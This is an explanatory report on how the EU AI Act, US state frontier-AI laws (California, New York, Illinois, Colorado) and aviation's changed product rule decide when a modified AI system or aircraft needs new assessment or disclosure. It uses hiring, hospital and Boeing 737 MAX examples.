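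**Wider use.** Suppose instead the retailer changes nothing in the software but uses it for every job it advertises, from accountants to warehouse managers. Schnurr treats an expansion within a single listed use as ambiguous. The vendor assessed the system for entry-level shop work, and the legal definition of purpose includes the specific context of use, which suggests that the expansion counts as a change of purpose. But a substantial modification has to be "a change to an AI system", and the retailer could argue that it has only used an unchanged system for more jobs. It would then probably be breaching its separate duty to follow the vendor's instructions. Treating the expansion as a change of purpose protects applicants better, because nobody has tested whether the system can judge accountants.

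**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's relative performance across demographic groups may shift slightly. If the vendor's first assessment covered this retraining and set limits on its effects, the retraining is not a substantial modification as long as its effects stay within those limits. Otherwise, the classification depends on whether the shift affects compliance.

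Suppose the original system shortlisted 31 percent of qualified women and 32 percent of qualified men, and the retrained one shortlists 25 and 34 percent. This nine-point gap very plausibly affects compliance with the requirements on data and accuracy. A two-point gap probably would not, but the retailer has to run the comparison to measure the gap. Companies often have to repeat some of the tests in this way just to learn whether the law requires a new assessment.

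**New scoring weights.** The HR department uses the settings page in the vendor's software to change how much each competency counts towards a candidate's score and how high the cut-off for the shortlist is. (These scoring weights are unrelated to the weights inside a neural network.) The department has not altered any code or training data, but the system may now pose different risks. For example, if an unbroken work history now counts for more, people who have taken parental leave may drop down the ranking.

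The vendor supplied the settings page, so it presumably foresaw that customers would change the settings, but it may not have assessed what the changes would do. If it tested the system across the whole permitted range, the retailer can rely on the first assessment. If it tested only the default settings, the retailer could make a substantial modification, and so become a provider, by choosing an unusual combination. A careful vendor would limit the settings to the range it has tested.

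Suppose a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its high-risk system with a newer version, and this significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. This is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it, because accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor stays the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

The same update may have a different result under the model rules. Under the lifecycle rule, the newer version can be the same model as the older one if both come from the same pre-training run, so the vendor may have a new system even though the developer has no new model. The vendor is in a harder position if the developer updates the model behind an API without warning. The vendor's system then changes without any action by the vendor, and the definition does not require that the provider itself cause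 the change. Vendors therefore have good reason to insist on a fixed model version and on notice before it changes.

Testing the replacement on real applicants could also make the duties apply earlier. Providers often test a new version on a random share of users. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It separately allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, but these require a testing plan, registration, oversight by authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that skips these steps and sends 5 percent of applicants to the new model may already have put a modified system into use without an assessment.

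### A hospital where one update affects other systems

Schnurr's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. Before an operation, the first estimates the patient's risk of major complications and of death within 30 days. An anaesthesia system uses this estimate to suggest drug doses during surgery. After the operation, a monitoring system watches for signs that the patient is getting worse, with tighter alarm thresholds for patients rated high-risk. A bed-management system then uses the monitoring system's output to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

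The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described such updates in advance, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the monitoring vendor calibrated its alarms to the old scores. Suppose the old version rated 20 percent of patients as high-risk and the new one rates 12 percent. The 8 percent who are no longer rated high-risk now get the looser alarm thresholds, and nobody has checked whether those thresholds are safe for them. The bed-management system may then underestimate how many of them need to stay.

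Nobody has changed the monitoring system, so it is hard to say that its vendor has modified it. The risk system has improved, and its vendor followed its plan. The hospital connected the systems but may never have considered how they would behave together after an update. Schnurr concludes that the definition gives no obvious way to determine where the modification occurred or who is responsible for it.

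Requiring more from the advance plan would partly solve this problem. The risk vendor could commit to keeping the share of patients in each risk class within stated limits, or to warning customers before that share changes. The monitoring vendor could state which range of risk scores it has tested and have its software raise an alert when scores fall outside that range. Either measure would have caught this interaction, though they would not cover every possible one.

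### How companies can influence the result

In most of these cases, whether a change requires a new assessment depends on what the provider included in the first one, and the provider chooses how broad to make it. A broad assessment costs more at the start, but fewer updates will need a new one. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since it also determines which companies must do later reassessments.

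Providers have the opposite incentive when they describe a system's intended purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, suggest that providers may describe it narrowly. A narrow description reduces the testing they have to do, and a customer that goes beyond it may become the provider in their place. A vendor's cheapest strategy may therefore be to foresee every update it might want to make but very few of the uses its customers might want.

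Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers, the companies that use AI systems, may also try to avoid being classed as providers. They may adapt a high-risk system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue that they haven't changed it enough to become providers. The researchers present both strategies as hypotheses, since there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote.

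The deployer's legal argument is weak. The definition depends on the effect of a change and does not distinguish between prompts and training. An instruction to prefer candidates without employment gaps could affect compliance as much as fine-tuning on biased hiring decisions. Schnurr also lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may raise a system's risk. The tactic could still work in practice, because an authority may never find out that a prompt has changed. An employee can rewrite a prompt in a minute, while fine-tuning leaves behind training data, a computing bill and a new set of weights.

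### Small changes that add up

A provider can also pass the limit gradually. Suppose a vendor retrains its system every month, and each round widens the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates by half a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the gap has grown by six percentage points.

The law arguably covers this already. The definition refers to the first conformity assessment, so the vendor should compare each new version with the one it assessed, rather than with last month's. On that reading, one of the updates will eventually take the system outside the assessed range and count as substantial. But the definition also requires that compliance be affected "as a result of" the change, and the vendor can reply that half a point was not enough to affect compliance.

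Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Individual routine updates would stay outside the rules. The paper gives no interval or cost estimate, and Schnurr warns that the added burden would have to be weighed against the benefit.

The check need not be very expensive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems and models into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, but a provider that has kept its original test set can rerun it for much less. If the check finds too much change, a full reassessment follows, and its cost is harder to predict. The check seems worth having for systems that change every month. The Code of Practice already includes something similar in its six-month updates for the most capable models.

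### General-purpose systems without a first assessment

A general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot that a company licenses for all its staff, has normally not undergone a conformity assessment because nobody sells it for a high-risk use. The test for substantial modification cannot be applied in the usual way because there is no assessed version to compare it with. The main legal question is whether someone has given it a high-risk purpose.

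A company that builds such an assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as the hospital software firm did when it added a ranking feature for nursing jobs.

The answer is less clear when HR staff rank candidates by hand but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr gives a similar example of university teachers who use an assistant to write sample solutions and then mark students' exams against them. A strict reading would make many employers and universities providers of high-risk systems, while a lenient one would let an assistant shape hiring decisions without any assessment, as long as a person made the final list. The Act has an exception for systems that only perform a preparatory task, but a comparison of candidates can easily determine the result before anyone starts ranking.

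The rules fit systems that act on their own even less well. A provider might give its assistant tools and the ability to plan, and a customer might then ask it to "sort out the staffing problem in the Leeds office". If the assistant starts screening applicants, it is operating in a high-risk area although nobody decided to use it there. Article 25 covers a party that modifies the intended purpose of a system, and in this case neither the provider nor the customer has clearly done so. Adding the tools may have been the most important change, but it was not a substantial modification, because the assistant was not a high-risk system at the time.

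### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, even in draft. It had included them in its plans for 2026, in the notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission's *Article 96* page sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for some other guidelines.

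In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were due by 2 February and deal only with classification, with guidance on companies' duties to follow. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not normally require a new assessment, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. The criteria would include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr also proposes that the guidelines cover changes outside the model, such as new safety filters or changes to human oversight. Where feasible, Schnurr favours numerical thresholds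 based on performance rather than compute.

Lists of examples would settle many ordinary cases, such as annual retraining on the same kind of data. They would be less useful for deciding how far a provider may use its first assessment to exempt later changes. That question is probably more urgent, because providers of recruitment systems have to complete their first assessments before December 2027, and what they write in them will determine which later changes count as substantial.

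## How US states and other countries treat modified models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The laws don't define "substantially modified". Instead, they require the biggest developers to write their own test for it and follow that test.

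### California's threshold and report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only a few models were thought to exceed California's threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The Endowment expected other large laboratories to follow soon.

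The statute counts compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a frontier model if its developer later spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The statute has no equivalent of the European Commission's list of what to include. Its phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning would naturally cover the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which the EU's narrower count probably leaves out.

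A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A "large frontier developer", which is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document many already publish with a new model to describe its testing.

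SB 53 does not prescribe any test for a modified model. A large developer summarises the assessments that its own published safety framework requires, so it may have little to summarise if the framework requires none for a certain kind of update.

Retraining a model for the developer's own staff does not trigger a report, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Large developers must still send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer also has 15 days to report an unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights if the change results in death or injury.

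An older California law, which does not depend on the 10^26 threshold, covers many more products. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data each time they release a system or a "substantial modification" of one.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and the company must comply with that framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

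This leaves companies a lot of freedom. One could use a multiple of effective compute, as some older company policies did, and another could use scores on dangerous-capability tests. The same update could then require a report from one company but not the other. A company can also loosen its test later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

This freedom is probably limited. The duty to publish a report is separate from the duty to describe the test, so the attorney general could argue that an update was substantial even if it wasn't under the company's own framework. Frontier developers with lower revenue don't have to write a framework, but they must still publish the basic report for a substantially modified model and work out for themselves what "substantially modified" means.

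Little public evidence shows how developers have applied the phrase "substantially modified" in 2026. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Its announcement describes the risks and safeguards that the framework covers, but not how the company decides that a model has been substantially modified. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated two days before SB 53 took effect, declares compliance with the law in general terms. A new version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June.

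The lack of evidence results partly from how the rule works. If a company publishes a system card with every named release, nobody needs to know whether it considered the release a substantial modification. The test matters most when a company updates a model without changing its name. If the company decides that the update is too small to report, it has nothing to publish.

### Whether a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer

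Suppose a software company takes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts, using 10^20 FLOP. The result is still a frontier model, because its total compute is above the threshold. It is less clear whether the software company is now a frontier developer.

On a narrow reading of SB 53, the software company is not a frontier developer, because it used a millionth of the computing power needed to meet the threshold. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power.

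On a cumulative reading of California's statute, a developer that fine-tunes a model counts the original training compute toward the threshold for being a frontier developer. The statute defines a frontier developer by reference to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require fine-tuners to count the original model's compute.

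The narrow reading fits the statute's wording better. If the total mattered regardless of who did the training, the legislature could have stopped at "a person who has trained a frontier model", and the clause about what that person used would add nothing. The legislature also stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The cumulative reading would also be hard to comply with, since a company often cannot find out how much compute was used to train an open model. Curl gives the example of Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, did not disclose the figure.

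Curl sees a problem with either reading. Under the cumulative reading, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version for customer service. Under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor and the legal software firm Harvey could offer near-frontier products built on open models without being covered. The law probably doesn't cover Cursor's Composer 2 under either reading. Assuming Cursor's reported share of the compute is right, the total would pass 10^26 FLOP only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 130 trillion tokens, which is unlikely.

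This dispute matters less for light fine-tuning than it first appears. Even if the software company is a frontier developer, it can argue that it has not deployed a "new" or "substantially modified" model and so does not have to publish a transparency report. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company the size of Airbnb would also have to write a full framework, which is a heavy burden for fine-tuning a customer-service assistant.

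The narrow reading leaves a gap much like the one in the EU guidelines. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used 10^26 FLOP itself.

The original developer's duties are also unclear when someone else modifies its model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article, argues that the original developer could be fined for modifications it did not control, and proposes adding a sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for it. The enacted provision has no such sentence. But the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and a developer that only published the original weights has not deployed someone else's modified version.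 The risk is greater for a developer that sells fine-tuning through an API, because it makes the modified version available itself.

Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google but not Airbnb. Curl also suggests that a distilled model's compute total may need to include the compute used to train its teacher model.

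California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition to the legislature, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Both of Curl's proposals do badly on these points as long as developers keep their compute figures private.

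### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers had opened by mid-November.

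The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost exactly the same definitions as California's law, including the 10^26 threshold, and is equally ambiguous about fine-tuners. It also requires the same report for a substantially modified model, and large developers must describe their own test for substantial modification. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the Act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That helps most businesses, but the exclusion may not cover companies that fine-tune a model, because they do more than build an application on it.

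New York's Act differs in two ways that could matter for modified models. Its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, so companies that planned a training project together could not stay below the threshold by dividing it. More importantly, the state office that administers the Act can make rules to implement it, so the office could define "substantially modified", or decide who counts the original compute, without waiting for the legislature.

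The amendment also seems to have removed a useful provision that could have covered some distilled models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, which also covered some models with abilities similar to a frontier model's if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition counts only the compute of the original training run and later modifications, so it excludes the teacher's training if the student starts from random weights.

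New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years or when its information materially changes. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so retraining a model does not by itself require a new statement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

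Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two states.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. The auditor would check compliance with the framework and reporting duties and could see unredacted documents. This could give outsiders their first real chance to find out whether a company applies its own test for substantial modification consistently, because an auditor, unlike the public, could look at the updates the company chose not to report.

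### The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

California earlier came close to adopting a numerical threshold for modifications. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, as well as any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

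A later version of SB 1047 added a cost test, which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes as a division of responsibility. The company that fine-tuned a model was responsible for the result if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or more. Otherwise, the original developer was responsible.

The compute test would probably have decided most cases. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 17 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $34 million, well above the $10 million minimum. The cost test would matter only if the price per chip-hour fell below about 60 cents.

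SB 1047's threshold was a fixed amount of compute, whereas the EU's depends on the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047's was less than a third of that. The table compares two modifications of this model, one using 10^20 FLOP and the other 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 17 percent of the original compute.

| Rule | Modification of 10^20 FLOP | Modification of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
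|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Modifier is normally not a provider | Modifier is normally not a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer responsible | Modifier responsible |
| SB 53, narrow reading | Modifier is not a frontier developer | Modifier is not a frontier developer |
| SB 53, cumulative reading | Modifier is a frontier developer | Modifier is a frontier developer |

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have been stricter than the one-third rule for every original model above 10^26 FLOP, and the difference grows with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would have been 3 percent of the original compute. But the fine-tuning test would not have covered original models below 10^26 FLOP, while the one-third rule applies to general-purpose models of any size.

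SB 1047 would also have made someone responsible for every modification of a covered model, whereas the EU guidelines leave open who is responsible for some modifications. The drawback was that the developer of an open model would have been responsible for many changes it never saw.

### Colorado's modification test

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before the main duties applied, but kept part of the Act's modification test. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law regulates automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people, such as hiring, regardless of training compute.

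Under Colorado's new law, someone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a tool so that it becomes covered by the law counts as its developer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. A retailer that buys shift-planning software and rebuilds it to rank job applicants would therefore be the developer of a covered tool, much as it would become the provider of a high-risk system in the EU.

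The outcome may differ if the tool already ranked applicants. In the EU, a retailer that adds an unplanned video-analysis feature to such a tool probably becomes its provider. Colorado's law already covered the tool before the change, so the retailer does not seem to become a developer on the ground that it brought the tool under the law. It would still have whatever duties apply to it as a user of the tool.

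Developers must give the companies that use their tools documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. They must also notify them of material updates and of intentional and substantial modifications, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. Such notice would help in the earlier case of a vendor whose system changes because someone updated its underlying model. However, the notice is not a new assessment, and nobody has to approve the modified tool before it goes back into use.

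### Proposals for a federal law

Congress had not enacted a comparable federal law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether one would settle what counts as a modified model. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed that developers update a model's system card if they "substantially revised" the model. Anthropic's later summary of the proposal uses "substantially modified", the phrase in the state laws, without defining it.

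When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must align them with any federal definition of a frontier model as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress specified whether a developer who fine-tunes a model counts the compute used to train the original, the department would probably recommend that California's legislature adopt the same rule.

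### The rules side by side

The EU rows are included for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Unit measured | Who is bound | Duty created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Significant modification, usually one using more than a third of the original training compute | Share of original compute, as an indication | Downstream modifier | Provider's duties, limited to the modification unless the model carries systemic risk |
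| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Effect of the change | Whoever makes the change | New conformity assessment |
| California, SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | 10^26 FLOP in total for coverage; the large developer's own test for the modification | Frontier developers | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers |
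| California, training-data law | Releasing a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one | No compute measure | Developer of the system | Documentation of training data |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but a state office can make rules | Frontier developers | Same report as SB 53 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers | Same report, plus a yearly audit of large developers from 2028 |
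| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027 unless delayed) | Intentional and substantial modification | Whether the tool becomes a covered one; for notices, whether the change is substantial | Whoever makes the tool a covered one; existing developers | Documentation and notice to companies using the tool |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Absolute compute and cost | Company that fine-tuned the model | Reasonable care to prevent severe harm |

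## How aviation decides when a changed aircraft must be certified again

Aviation law separates three questions that AI laws tend to combine: whether a change needs approval, whether it makes the aircraft a new design, and which edition of the safety standards the changed aircraft must meet. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Manufacturers often produce a certified design for decades, changing it over time.

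The FAA first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. Fifty years later it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth model derived from the original, by amending the existing certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Reviewers later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed aircraft, so the case is a good test of that procedure.

### The three decisions

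Section 21.93 of the federal aviation regulations, in Part 21, classes a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness (*Changes to Type Certificates*, eCFR, the government's online text, August 2026). Every other change is major. The FAA may approve a minor change before seeing any supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the applicable standards.

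A voluntary change that may make an airliner louder is an "acoustical change", and the noise rules apply to it even if it is minor in every other respect. Changes that may increase emissions or worsen fuel efficiency have similar categories.

The second decision is whether the aircraft needs a new type certificate. Section 21.19, in eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires one if the FAA finds the change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation" of compliance. Otherwise the FAA amends the old certificate or issues a supplemental one. Companies other than the manufacturer also use supplemental certificates to get their modifications approved.

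The third decision concerns the standards. The FAA keeps tightening its design standards, and section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition applies. The starting point is that the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies. The company may use older standards, though none older than those in the existing certificate, in three situations:

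- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it "do not remain valid". The FAA must also consider the change together with all earlier relevant design changes. The rule is more lenient for very light aircraft.

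The FAA's advisory circular on the rule classifies common changes. Moving an airliner's engines from the wings to the body is extensive enough to need a new certificate. Converting a passenger aircraft into a freighter by adding a cargo door is significant, since it alters both the structure and the assumption that the aircraft carries passengers. Replacing steel brakes with carbon ones is not significant. An earlier edition, *AC 21.101-1* (2003), treats every minor change as not significant, so classifying a change as minor at the first step also decides the third.

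The FAA introduced the present rule in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and changing old ones more often, as it explains in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Small changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product", the agency wrote in a 2013 notice. The rule originally required the "changed product" to comply, which could have meant the whole aircraft. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects.

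The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same three steps under nearly the same rule numbers: 21.A.91, 21.A.19 and 21.A.101. FAA slides describe the 2016 edition of the advisory circular as harmonised with the guidance of EASA, Canada and Brazil. UK CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, the British copy of the European rule, does not class a change as minor if it appreciably affects "operational suitability data", which include the training pilots need for the aircraft. The US definition of a minor change does not mention training, which became a central issue with the 737 MAX.

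### How the 737 MAX kept the old certificate

After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The report of this Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives the findings of the whole team, but its recommendations are members' proposals that the team did not have to agree on.

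Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012. The aircraft had new engines, a modified structure to carry them, new winglets and new flight-control software. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), FAA staff had no doubt that it qualified as a derivative of the earlier 737. The MAX had to meet some standards from 1967, some in force when Boeing applied, and some from the years between.

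One exception allowed the MAX to meet only parts of the latest rule on cockpit alerts. Boeing argued that the MAX should stay similar to the previous 737 because differences could confuse pilots. This argument assumed that MAX pilots would already have flown the older model, but airlines such as Air Canada bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

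### MCAS and its late increase in authority

The new software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added it because the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling standards in tight turns at high speed.

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff that cites Boeing's engineering documents.

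The new limit was about four times the old one, but the change mattered for another reason too. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds:

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

If the earlier version moved at the same rate, it would have reached its limit after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilots were expected to do anything. The stronger version could keep moving for more than nine seconds, so the aircraft's safety depended much more on how quickly the pilots reacted.

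JATR found no studies that supported the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and several in which pilots took far longer to respond. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a test pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to a normal position each time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

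Both crashes began with a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An earlier version that Boeing built for a military tanker used at least two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

The changed product rule gave Boeing no particular reason to look at the sensors. They were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect how they worked. But a sensor fault could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. JATR members therefore recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the areas that a company must assess.

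### What the FAA knew

JATR found that Boeing never updated the relevant safety assessment after the change. Boeing had analysed Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case.

The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives a slightly different account, based on a review by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. A revised hazard assessment from 2016 found that a false activation of MCAS would be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to react, but Boeing did not send it to the FAA. In both accounts, the FAA did not receive an analysis of the stronger version of MCAS.

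The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment was unaware of the increase when he recommended letting Boeing itself approve the assessment. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker software.

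Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In June 2013 its employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, because emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and House investigators could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

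Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it operate in test flights. This may well be true. According to JATR, the information was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that hardly anyone could understand it as a whole.

The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

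### What the reviewers recommended and what changed

JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for self-contained changes. The rule did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or how pilots respond. The guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial. The regulations left "substantial", "affect" and "material" undefined, and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. The AI Act and the Code of Practice leave similar terms undefined.

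JATR members' main proposal was to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to treat the whole aircraft as affected by a change until it had shown otherwise. They also asked for criteria to identify designs too old to support modern safety improvements, since the 737 still had the basic electronic architecture of the 1960s.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has also used review boards for new technology. Their tasks include checking whether the right offices took part in a certification. A Union College library guide lists the MAX's return to service and the Boeing 777X as examples of their use. In 2024 the FAA updated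 its requirements for system safety assessments, after JATR members had asked it to speed up that update.

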